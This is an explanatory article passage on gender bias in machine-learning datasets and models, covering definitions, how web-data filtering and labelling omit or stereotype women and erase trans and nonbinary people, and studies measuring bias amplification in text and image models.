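# Gender bias in machine-learning data and models: omission of women, stereotypes, and erasure of trans and gender-diverse people

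## What counts as gender bias in machine learning

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a system that recognises faces or finishes sentences, engineers collect a large body of text, images or records, called the training data, and run a program that adjusts a model's internal numbers until its output fits the data. If women appear in the data less often than men, or mostly in certain roles, or if some people do not appear at all, a model can reproduce the pattern, exaggerate it or end up with the opposite one. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) released between April 2025 and June 2026, and found that gender bias was common but varied widely between models. An earlier test of twelve models, which the study cites, found a consistent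 tendency to favour women over men.

Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, define social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural imbalances of power, and they add that the term is normative and subjective. For example, a count can show that women make up 30% of the people in a set of documents, but calling that share biased requires a judgment about what it ought to be.

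Omission means that a group appears less often than a stated reference point implies, or not at all. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which women are the subject of fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies, where equal shares would give half. Stereotyping ties a group to particular roles or traits more strongly than the reference point implies. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes image-tagging systems that tag photographs of female doctors as "nurse". Erasure means that a dataset, a category scheme or a model leaves no place for an identity, or treats it as unreal. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Genderify, a service that purported to identify people's gender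 from a name, email address or username and sorted everyone into male or female. A dataset can have one of these faults without another. For example, a photo collection that shows equal numbers of women and men, but all the women in kitchens and all the men in offices, stereotypes both groups without omitting either.

### Sex, gender and pronouns

The US National Academies' consensus report *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) defines sex as a cluster of bodily traits that includes genitalia, gonads, chromosomes and hormones. In Western countries, medical staff usually assign sex at birth, as male or female, by looking at the genitals. An estimated 1.7% of people have intersex traits, meaning that their sex traits do not all correspond to a single sex. Gender includes a person's own sense of identity, how they express it in clothing or behaviour, and what their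 culture expects of them. A transgender (or trans) person's gender identity differs from the sex they were assigned at birth, while a cisgender person's corresponds to it. Nonbinary is an umbrella term for gender identities outside the binary of man and woman. "Trans and gender-diverse people" covers everyone whose gender differs from the one assigned at birth, including nonbinary people.

Misgendering is referring to someone by a gender that is not theirs, by accident or on purpose. In English it often happens through pronouns. Many trans and nonbinary people use the singular "they", and some use neopronouns, newer forms such as "xe" or "ze". Dev and colleagues stress that pronouns do not reliably indicate gender, since some nonbinary people use "he" or "she", and some people who use "they" are not nonbinary. Counting pronouns in a text therefore gives only a rough count of the people of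 each gender it mentions. Photographs pose a similar problem, since annotators who judge by appearance record perceived gender, which may differ from the person's own.

People dispute some of these definitions. The National Academies panel concedes that the line between biological sex and social gender is not clear-cut in practice, and that not everyone who fits its definition of transgender uses the word. Dev and colleagues warn that the whole English-language scheme poorly describes some non-Western identities, such as the muxes of Oaxaca, Mexico.

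### From raw records to a trained model

Bias can enter before anyone collects data. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) call this historical bias, which occurs when the world as it is conflicts with the values a model should reflect. For example, accurate records from a company that kept women out of senior posts will still show few women in them.

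The next stage is data collection. Most of the text for a language model comes from the public web, so the starting proportions depend on who writes there and whom they write about. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for a model whose training data anyone can inspect, starting with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If such an archive holds little text by or about a group, the group's omission starts at this stage. Suresh and Guttag point out that even a representative sample can serve a small group badly, because a model has few examples to learn from when a group makes up 5% of the population, and will tend to be less reliable about that group.

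The Olmo team then removed most of the pages. A blocklist removed addresses with spam or adult content, simple rules removed pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and a language detector kept only English. These steps cut the pool by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates cut it to 9.7 billion. Software sorted the rest into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, with quality measured by resemblance to question-and-answer and chatbot text that the team had chosen as good examples. The final mix gave science and software pages more than their natural share. About one in 80 web documents from the original crawl ended up in the training data.

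Filtering rules can change who is represented in a dataset even if they don't mention gender. A preference for software pages favours text about an occupation in which most workers are men, so it can lead to the omission of women. Blocklists for adult content can lead to erasure. Katzman and colleagues note that when the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content, it also removed posts from queer communities.

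Many datasets also need labels, such as "smiling" or "suitable for the job", which people or other programs attach. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. A colleague whose model gives women low scores as job candidates also adds more data on women, but nothing changes. His labels came from human assessors who marked women down, so the new records had the same bias. This invented example shows why adding more data on women fixes some faults but not others. Labelling is also the most obvious way that erasure enters a dataset, because a scheme with only two options, male and female, cannot record that someone is nonbinary.

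Training proceeds in stages. In pretraining, the program adjusts the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text, which runs to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. The result is a base model, which continues a text in ways that resemble its training data. Stereotyping can enter at this stage, because words that often appear together in the data, such as "nurse" and "she", become likely to appear together in the output. If the skew is larger in the output than in the data, researchers call this bias amplification.

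Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and often also reward it for answers that pass some check. The data are far smaller than the pretraining data, but they can shift a skew in either direction. Thaler and colleagues found that the post-trained versions of an earlier OLMo model portrayed women in most occupations more often than its base version did.

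Some faults show up only later. A test set with few dark-skinned women will not expose a face classifier that fails on them. A single model for all patients may do poorly if a disease looks different in women and men. A tool designed to advise a recruiter may in practice make the decision.

### Portrayal and allocation

Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm that a skew can cause: representational harm, which concerns how a system portrays a group, and allocative harm, which concerns who gets a job, a loan or a correct diagnosis. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) divides allocative harm into lost opportunities and economic loss. A female doctor tagged as a nurse may lose nothing herself. According to Katzman and colleagues, the harm is to the standing of women as a group, which such tags lower slightly each time someone sees them.

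Medical diagnosis is an example of bias in allocation. According to research that Suresh and Guttag cite, doctors more often misdiagnose women, or fail to diagnose them, for conditions in which self-reported pain is a symptom. A recorded diagnosis is therefore a poor proxy for having the disease, and a model trained on those records may also miss the disease in women.

Biased portrayals can lead to biased allocation, as when a recruiter absorbs the idea that engineers are men. Researchers draw the line between the two differently. When a system works worse for women, Gallegos and colleagues classify the unequal performance as representational harm, Thaler and colleagues treat it as a matter of allocation, and *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) puts it in a separate category. Researchers also disagree about whether a representational harm is something a system does or the effect this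 has on people, as the competing schemes collected in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) show.

Fixing one kind of bias can also cause another. If developers delete all gender tags from an image tagger, it can no longer misgender anyone through a tag, but it will describe a photograph of suffragists marching with "people", "walking" and "street". Katzman and colleagues count that as erasure, since the picture makes little sense unless you know that the marchers are women.

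### Three reference points

Suppose women make up 48% of an occupation's workforce, 30% of the people shown in that occupation in a model's training data, and 15% of those in the stories the model writes. The table gives each gap between these invented figures in percentage points.

| Reference point | Workforce (48%) | Training data (30%) | Model output (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (50%) | −2 | −20 | −35 |
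| Workforce statistics (48%) | | −18 | −33 |
| Training data (30%) | | | −15 |

The output is 35 points below equal shares, and "biased" in this sense means that it departs from an ideal of parity. It is 33 points below the workforce share, where "biased" means that it misrepresents who does the job. It is also 15 points below the share in the training data, where "biased" means that the model has added a skew of its own by halving the share it learned from. The 35 points consist of 2 between parity and the workforce, 18 between the workforce and the data, and 15 between the data and the output. This breakdown does not show what caused the gaps, because the training text includes novels, old newspapers and pages from other countries, and nobody chose it as a sample of today's workers.

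If 30% of the people in the model's output were women, the model would match its training data and so amplify nothing, but its output would be 18 percentage points below women's share of the real workforce. An output of 48% women would match the workforce and be nearly equal between women and men, though it would be 18 points above the share in the training data.

Thaler and colleagues used all three reference points in one study. To measure amplification, they subtracted the share of women in the training data from the share in the model's texts for each occupation, then averaged the differences. The invented occupation would score 15 − 30 = −15. Under their formula, a negative result counts as "de-amplification" because women's share has fallen, even though the skew towards men has grown. Averaging can also hide large differences between occupations, since −15 in one and +15 in another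 average to zero.

Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, measured bias as a distance instead, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a model's shares match the desired ones and grows as the shares move apart. It does not show which gender is over-represented, so when the desired shares are equal, a model that produces 15% women gets the same score as one that produces 85%. Whether a model counted as biased could depend on the standard chosen. Three older models, of a type that fills in missing words, were biased whether the standard was equal shares or US labour statistics. Newer Llama and Qwen models showed no bias when compared with equal shares, but notable bias when compared with the labour statistics.

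Researchers often choose a standard for practical reasons. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) uses a 50:50 split because there is no known true distribution of emotions by gender. For hiring, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) counts any statistically significant difference between female, male and nonbinary candidates as bias and uses the p-value to measure its size. This measure is unreliable because a p-value depends on the number of trials as well as the gap. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), which examines love stories about nurses, would accept either a gender-balanced set of characters or one that matches the real profession, which is about 87% women in the United States.

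No reference point is neutral. A standard of equal shares assumes that parity is the goal. Workforce figures reflect the history that produced them: in 2018 women were 5% of chief executives at Fortune 500 companies, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reproduce that number. The training-data standard gives a perfect score to a model that copies a badly skewed archive. As most studies apply them, all three standards also count everyone who is not a woman as a man, which leaves out nonbinary people. Often there is no figure that would allow studies to include them, because most US national surveys did not ask about gender identity when the National Academies reviewed them in 2022. Which standard is right remains in dispute, and in The Gradient's *A Brief Overview of Gender Bias in AI* (2024) the engineer Yennie Jun regards what it would mean to "fix" bias as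 more of a philosophical question than a technical one.

The evidence comes from several kinds of study. Dataset audits count who appears in the data and in what roles, but cannot show how a model trained on the data will behave. Measurements inside a model reveal associations that may never appear when the model is used. Prompt experiments vary a name or a pronoun and compare the answers, which isolates the effect of that change under test conditions. Researchers who audit systems in use examine the products people encounter, usually without seeing the data behind them. Training experiments change the data or the method and measure the effect, which gives the most direct evidence about causes. Only surveys and experiments with people can show how gender bias in these systems affects them.

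## Women and men in text and image datasets, and how closely models follow them

### Biographies on Wikipedia

Many language models learn partly from Wikipedia, and its biographies are easy to audit because each has one main subject. The figure of fewer than 18% women that Thaler and colleagues cite comes from an older count. Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteer editors who write missing articles about women, counted 430,722 biographies of women among 2,119,863 in English on 14 March 2026, or 20.32%. By 20 June, the share was 20.38% of 2,135,812. Going by these counts, about 29% of the biographies added in between were about women. If that rate held, women's share of all biographies would keep rising slowly but never exceed about 29%.

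Pictures have a similar gap. Whose Knowledge?, a group that campaigns for a more representative internet, says on its page *What we do* that women make up 21% of the images of people on Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia.

These figures use equal shares as the reference point, but comparing women and men in the same job can give a different answer. In *Women in blue?*, Bayer and Czarking0 (2026) review a census of 5,825 biology professors at US research universities. Until 2018 the women were less likely than the men to have a Wikipedia biography, but by 2022 the gap had reversed. The latest shares are 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men, according to PsyPost's *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page*. Editors from Women in Red created 78 of the 163 women's biographies added since 2015, so their campaign probably explains much of the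 change. The women with biographies had published less and started their careers later than the men with biographies, which suggests that men now need a stronger record to get an article.

Men still account for 278 of the 475 biographies because they hold most of the posts. A model trained on these pages therefore gets more text about male biologists than female ones, even though a woman in the field is now more likely than a man to have an article. Bayer and Czarking0 also describe a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany, where women in science and engineering had the same advantage and gender made no difference in other subjects.

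### Occupations in a text corpus

Most training text has no single subject, so auditors count words that appear together. Thaler and colleagues did this for Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens, and compared the results with the output of OLMo 7B, a language model that learned from it. They drew 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and split them into sentences. Then they looked for sentences that contain both the occupation and a gendered word such as "he", "husband" or "her". The count for an occupation *o* and a gender *g* is

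Cₒ(g) = Σ C(w, y) × 1[C(o, y) > 0]

where the sum runs over every word *w* on the list for that gender and every text *y*. C(w, y) is the number of times the word appears in the text, and the last term is 1 if the text mentions the occupation and 0 if it does not. Women's share is the female count divided by the female and male counts together. If sentences about plumbers contain 90 male words and 10 female ones, women's share is 10%. The method is crude: "The nurse handed him his coat" adds two male words to the count for nurses and says nothing about the nurse's gender.

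Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker had the highest share of women, at 84.8%. The average occupation was 25 percentage points away from an even split. The gap was 37 points in construction and 32 in computing and mathematics, but only 1 point in healthcare support, where most American workers are women. Thaler and colleagues attribute the small gaps in such sectors to the general shortage of women in the corpus, which offsets the stereotype. Comparing the corpus with workforce statistics instead of an even split would reveal that shortage.

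To test the base version of OLMo 7B, the team gave it 23 sentence openings, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and generated 50 continuations of each under four sampling settings. They counted a text as female or male only if it contained words for one gender and none for the other, and discarded the rest. In symbols, their amplification score, the average change in women's share, is

A = (1/N) × Σ (Gₒ − Tₒ)

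Here Gₒ is women's share of the generated texts about occupation o, Tₒ is their share in Dolma, and N is the number of occupations.

Across occupations, women's share in the base model's output closely tracked their share in the corpus, but was on average 8.52 points lower. Cleaning was the only sector in which it rose. In the two post-trained versions, women's share rose on average. OLMo 7B SFT was further trained on example answers, and OLMo 7B Instruct was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the change in women's share, in percentage points, for all occupations and for five sectors.

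| Sector | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | −8.52 | +10.53 | +27.12 |
| Life and social science | −5.38 | +31.62 | +51.78 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.06 | +20.70 | +50.87 |
| Cleaning | +2.69 | +11.17 | +29.33 |
| Construction | −7.29 | +4.90 | +9.95 |
| Installation and repair | −14.10 | −3.35 | +7.13 |

The Instruct model went past an even split and over-represented women in most occupations. Its output was on average 25 points from even, the same distance as Dolma. Women's share rose least in construction and repair, so some of the old stereotype remained.

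It is unclear why the skew reversed. The example answers used 61% male words and 39% female, so a model that copied them would still have written mostly about men. The preferred answers also leaned male, though less than the rejected ones (an imbalance of 12.8%, compared with 20.4%). Thaler and colleagues suggest that training the model away from the rejected answers pushed it towards writing about women, but they did not test this. They also had to change the prompts for the post-trained models, using requests such as "Describe a person who would be a good fit". Asking for an ideal candidate may itself produce more women than asking how a plumber spends the day. Separating the two effects would require using the same prompts at every stage of training, which open models such as Olmo 3 make possible.

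### People in web images

An image file does not record the gender of the people in it, so auditors have to label people before they can count them by gender. LAION-400M, which the German organisation LAION released in 2021, pairs links to about 400 million web images with their alt text, the short description a web page gives for people who cannot see the picture. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the 90.7% of images still online at the time of collection.

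A detection program drew a box around each person. The team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic labels for such small figures did not reliably match human labels. This left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images. Three AI models that interpret images then labelled a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team selected 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all with the same label from all three models, and used most of them to train a classifier. The classifier then labelled the whole dataset.

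The team checked each step. One person reviewed the boxes on 200 images and found 82.5% of the images fully correct. The classifier agreed with 97.2% of the labels in data the team had set aside, but this overstates its accuracy, because those labels came from the three models and covered pictures on which they agreed. On two datasets with human labels, the classifier scored 95% and 90%. Two people also labelled 648 images. Neither ever labelled someone female whom the classifier had labelled male, or the reverse, but they sometimes chose "unclear" where the classifier had picked a gender, for instance from the clothes of a mostly hidden person. All these labels record perceived gender, with no option for nonbinary people.

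In LAION-400M, about 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, with the rest mixed or unclear. Women are therefore about 45% of the people with a clear label, a much more even balance than in Dolma's sentences about occupations. But the two figures measure different things, because the LAION-400M figure includes every visible person, whether the picture comes from a clothing catalogue or a news report.

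Alt text differs between men and women more than their numbers do. Girrbach and colleagues collected images whose alt text contains any of 63 words related to crime, and found that men's share of these images was 57% higher than their share of the dataset. Among descriptions with a positive or negative tone, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The stereotype works against men, especially some groups of men. The team found that people whom the classifier labelled as Black or Middle Eastern also appeared with crime words more often than expected. The same words can describe a detective, a victim or an actor, so a match does not mean that the text calls the person a criminal.

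The team also had an AI model write a new caption for each person and searched the captions for recurring topics. Captions of men were more often about sports, while captions of women were more often about culture, traditional music and, for women labelled as white, beauty pageants and pregnancy.

### Sexualised and misogynist content

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, examined ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that drove much of the progress in image recognition during the 2010s. In the training images of ImageNet's best-known subset, face-analysis software detected 26,195 women and 71,439 men, making women about 27% of the people detected. Women outnumbered men in the categories for bikinis, miniskirts and bras.

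Prabhu and Birhane searched these categories by hand and confirmed 62 misogynist images. Some were pornographic, and others were photographs taken without consent of women on beaches or up their skirts. The auditors could easily identify people in such pictures with reverse image search. Most were women, including teachers, medical staff and professors. Sixty-two pictures among 1.2 million are unlikely to change what a model learns about women, so the clearest harm is to the women pictured.

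The same audit found racist and misogynist slurs among the labels of Tiny Images, a set of 80 million thumbnails. The labels came from WordNet, a database of English words that ImageNet also used, and nobody had removed the slurs. The curators withdrew Tiny Images after the press reported the findings. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes the explanation that the set was too large, and its images too small, for people to recognise their content. ImageNet's own team had judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive and planned to remove them.

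The problem returned in larger datasets. For *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) typed ordinary words into the search page for LAION-400M. Searches for words with even a slight link to women, such as "aunty", "mummy" and "Latina", returned pornography. The search software could have been at fault, so they also checked the dataset's text. Of the 37,769 entries that mention "Latina", 28.2% had a word such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the alt text or web address. The figure was 34.1% for "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, and 16.4% for "nun".

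LAION's filter had rated most of the "Desi" entries with these words as unlikely to be unsafe. The word list is crude, since "hot" and "adult" also appear in innocent descriptions. The count also had no comparison terms for men, so it shows how heavily some words for women are sexualised in the dataset, but not how much more than words for men.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, tested whether a bigger dataset dilutes such material by comparing LAION-400M with its successor LAION-2B-en, which has about two billion English entries. They ran 16 million samples of alt text through a program that detects misogyny and racism, and counted those it rated more than 50% likely to be hateful, aggressive or aimed at a particular group. The rate was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one. The increase was still about 12% when they compared the top of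 the first rate's margin of error with the bottom of the second's.

The auditors suggest the increase may have happened because LAION had loosened its test of whether an image and its text match. Their totals combine misogyny and racism, so the increase may not apply equally to women. They also found descriptions of sexual violence against women attached to inoffensive pictures, which a filter that checks only images would miss.

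LAION took LAION-400M and its largest dataset, LAION-5B, offline in December 2023 for a different reason. According to 404 Media, Stanford researchers had found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION (2024) later released a new version without the known links to such material. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that one of the new version's two forms also leaves out further sexual content.

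### How closely image models follow the data

Labels for a whole dataset allowed Girrbach and colleagues to test how well its contents predict the gender skew in image models. They took 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", from a list that Guilbeault and colleagues had used to study online images, and 356 from a second list. For each word, they found the images whose alt text contains it, kept those that show only women or only men, and calculated the share that show women.

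They then measured the skew in two kinds of model. CLIP converts pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. Its skew for a word is

d = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation describes how much the similarity varies across all the pictures. A positive score means that CLIP places the word closer to women. Stable Diffusion generates pictures from a written prompt, so its skew is simply women's share of the pictures it produces. The team aimed for 100 usable pictures per word from each of two versions.

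The skew in the model for each word rose roughly linearly with the skew in the data. R² is the share of the variation between words that a straight line accounts for. For CLIP and the first word list, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on which photographs of women and men the team used for the test. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. The claim that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of these models' gender bias is based on these results. The fit was weaker for the second word list, which has more adjectives and other general terms.

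About a third of the variation remains unexplained. Some of it may come from indirect associations. If a word often appears near "nurse", a model could link it to women even when no women appear in the word's pictures. Errors in the labels would also scatter the points. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three percentage points, so the choice of a straight line accounts for little of the unexplained variation.

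R² also does not measure how far a model's overall share of women differs from the share in its data. If a model showed exactly 20 percentage points fewer women than the data for every word, the results would still lie on a straight line and R² would be 1.

The correlation does not prove that these images caused the bias, because nobody changed the dataset and retrained a model to test this. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, and the team assumed that LAION-400M has a similar mix of images. Another large collection of web images with the same stereotypes might predict the output about as well. One of the models that helped label the training images belongs to the same family that was used to label the generated ones. If these models misjudge certain pictures in both sets, the shared errors could make the correlation look stronger than it is.

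### When models exaggerate the data

The usual measure of bias amplification comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017). The study used imSitu, a set of photographs labelled with the activity and the person doing it. In the training images, 33% of the people cooking were men. A model trained on them labelled only 16% of the cooks in new pictures as men.

Their bias score is a gender's share of the people doing an activity:

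b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

where c(o, g) is the number of images that show activity *o* with gender *g*, and the sum covers both genders. To measure amplification, they take the gender with the larger share in the training data and calculate how much that share grows in the model's predictions. For cooking, women's share rises from 67% to 84%, an amplification of 17 points. The mean over all activities is

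A = (1/N) × Σ (b̃ − b*)

where b* is the share in the training data and b̃ is the share in the predictions.

Amplification averaged 5.0 points across 212 activities in imSitu, and 7.2 points for activities in which one gender had more than 70% of the training images. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. In a second dataset, which links people to objects such as forks and keyboards, the average was 3.6 points. Zhao and colleagues note that a simple classifier trained only for accuracy can learn to give the most common answer every time, because its mistakes about the minority barely lower its score. A similar pressure could explain why the most lopsided activities became more lopsided in the model's predictions.

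The team also tried a correction that keeps the predictions for a whole set of pictures within five points of the training ratios. It cut amplification by 40.5% in imSitu and by 47.5% in the second dataset, with almost no loss of accuracy. The correction aims to match the gender ratios in the training data, so the model would still label most of the cooks as women.

Later studies changed the formula, and the different versions can give conflicting answers for the same result. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) measures how far women's share is from 50% in the output and subtracts its distance from 50% in the data. Thaler and colleagues measure the change in women's share and keep its sign. The table applies all three measures to cooking, to the engineers in Seshadri and colleagues' data, and to an invented job in which the majority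 changes from men to women.

| Women's share in data and output | Zhao and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues | Thaler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking: 67% to 84% | +17 | +17 | +17 |
| Engineer: 25% to 10% | +15 | +15 | −15 |
| Invented job: 40% to 70% | −30 | excluded | +30 |

For cooking and engineering together, the first two measures give an average of 16 points, while the third gives 1 because opposite changes cancel out. The third measure is useful for checking whether women appear more or less often overall, but the first two are better for detecting whether stereotypes have grown stronger.

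Seshadri and colleagues then challenged this comparison. They generated pictures of 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with training images whose captions name the same occupation. Amplification averaged 12.57 points, but the captions differed from the prompts in ways that affect this result. The prompts never mention gender, whereas 59.5% of the captions do, and caption writers mention it more often when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions stated the mechanic's gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics.

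Women were 40% of the engineers in pictures whose captions state a gender, 10% in pictures whose captions do not, and 25% overall. The model's pictures of engineers contained 10% women, so it appeared to exaggerate the skew compared with the overall figure, but it matched the pictures whose captions, like its prompt, did not state a gender. Some words also have different meanings in captions and prompts. "President" in a caption often refers to the head of a company, but the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produces pictures of heads of state.

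When Seshadri and colleagues left out captions that state a gender, average amplification fell from 12.57 to 8.66 points. Choosing the captions closest in wording to the prompts brought it down to 6.76, and doing both brought it to 4.35. Using the captions themselves as prompts reduced it to 0.68, but this slightly understates the model's amplification because some captions, such as "female mechanic", specify gender. Among captions without such words, amplification was 2.05 points, which is small but more than chance would explain.

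Mismatched wording therefore accounts for much of the apparent amplification in this model, but perhaps not all of it, since two of the four prompts still produced a clear excess after both corrections. The choice of prompt could even reverse the skew. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Some of the remaining skew could also come from the version of CLIP that Stable Diffusion relies on, whose training data are not public. Whatever the cause, someone who types a short prompt still gets pictures in which nine out of ten engineers are men.

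The same objection applies to the base version of OLMo 7B. Thaler and colleagues prompted the model with openings that never state a gender, and compared its output with every sentence in their sample that pairs an occupation with a gendered word. If writers specify gender mainly when it is unusual, as in "male nurse", the corpus will overstate women's share in jobs that men dominate. Part of the 8.52-point drop could then come from the choice of sentences rather than the model.

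## How data filters and two-category labels leave people out

The datasets in the previous section are much smaller than the raw data they came from. LAION-400M, for example, contains only the image-text pairs that passed an automatic filter, which rejected most of the candidates. Counting the people in a finished dataset does not show who was filtered out, so several teams have compared data before and after filtering.

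### Word blocklists

A blocklist filter deletes every page that contains any word on a chosen list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines the effect of this filtering on the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web text used to train models such as T5. C4's blocklist began as a way to keep obscene suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. It includes "sex", so the filter removes pages about sex discrimination at work as well as pornography.

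The blocklist cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, removing about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The deleted documents were about three times as long as the others on average, probably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 deleted documents and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Some of the others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care, and some consisted of hate speech.

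To find out which groups lost most, the team searched for 22 sets of identity words and calculated the pointwise mutual information between each set and deletion:

PMI = log [ P(mentioned and deleted) / (P(mentioned) × P(deleted)) ]

The score is zero if the blocklist removes documents containing the word at the average rate, and rises as it removes them more often. If the blocklist deletes 8% of all documents but 32% of those that mention the word, the fraction inside the brackets is 4. Words for sexual orientation, including "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "heterosexual", had the highest scores. The search also covered "transgender", "nonbinary", "women" and "men", but the team did not single these out. The result is therefore strong evidence about lesbian, gay and bisexual people, but weaker evidence about trans people.

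The team also read a sample of 50 deleted documents. In that sample, 22% of the documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample is small, but it suggests that the blocklist mostly caught what it was meant to catch, but also deleted many of the ordinary pages that could have balanced the pornography. Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists and expect models to work worse on text about the affected groups, though they did not train a model to check.

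### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier scores the whole page instead of looking for particular words. Developers choose a set of pages they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles or pages linked from Reddit, and a second set at random from the web. A program learns which words distinguish the two sets, then scores each new page by its resemblance to the good set. Developers drop low-scoring pages or keep fewer of them. A well-written page about wedding dresses can fail if the good set contains little on the subject.

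In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested whose pages such filters drop. They collected 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page, and took one other page from each site. From the descriptions, they extracted topics, locations and social roles, such as "software engineer" or "mother". They then ran the other pages through ten filters, some of which judged quality while the rest checked that the text was in English.

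The team did not record gender, because few website owners state it and guessing would introduce errors, so the study offers only indirect evidence about women. When set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, a classifier based on Reddit links removed 17% of a website cluster labelled "fashion, women", and one based on pages that Wikipedia cites removed 19%. A classifier based on Wikipedia itself removed 20% of the pages by people who call themselves "momma". When the Reddit-based classifier kept only the highest-scoring tenth, it kept 43% of the pages by game developers and 34% of those by software engineers.

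However, the Reddit-based classifier removed 31% of the pages by home inspectors, most of whom are men, and "mummy" was among the roles that two of the English-language checks kept most often. Many low-scoring fashion pages were shop listings of product names and specifications. The filters therefore seem to respond mainly to subject and format, which affects women when they write about subjects missing from the reference set.

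Some people barely appear in the data even before filtering. Lucy and colleagues found about 21 websites, out of 10.3 million, whose owners' descriptions mainly use neopronouns.

### Filters that match images to text

Image datasets need a different filter, because the alt text on many websites does not describe the picture. The usual method relies on CLIP, the model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers. The filter calculates the similarity between the two lists:

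s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where *u* represents the picture and *v* the text. A pair stays if *s* is above a threshold, which was 0.3 for LAION-400M. The makers of DataComp, a benchmark for building image datasets, instead kept the 30% of pairs with the highest scores.

CLIP's own associations affect the score. Earlier research found that it labels pictures of men as "executive" or "doctor" more often than it does pictures of women. If it links executives with men, a photograph of a woman with the text "executive" may score too low to pass the filter, even though the description is correct.

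Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied DataComp's filter to 12.8 million image-text pairs. Text that mentioned "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" or "transgender" failed more often than text with other identity words. This matches the pattern in C4, even though DataComp's filter wasn't designed to detect offensive content.

To count women and men in the pictures, the team ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 images, of which about 11,000 showed exactly one face. Male faces outnumbered female ones by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. A second method of assigning gender gave a similar result, with 25% of pictures of women and 28% of pictures of men passing the filter. Girls passed more often than boys, but women in their sixties passed less often than men of the same age.

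The filter also favoured some stereotyped descriptions. Text containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often when it mentioned women than when it mentioned men, while text containing "technology", "career" or "person" passed more often when it mentioned men. The filtered data can therefore be more stereotyped than the raw data even where the number of women barely changes.

Text that mentions "woman" or "women" nevertheless passed 61% of the time, compared with 30% for all pairs and 48% for English ones. The loss of women thus appears in the pictures and in certain kinds of description, not in every mention of them. Hong and colleagues caution that their comparison does not prove that CLIP rejects a group as such, because some groups may appear more often on websites with poor alt text.

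### Filters that remove more women, and filters that remove more men

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven text filters on the same documents. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents from an August 2024 web crawl, identified the people named in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. An average sample contained 128,025 mentions of people, and 21.5% of those mentions were of women.

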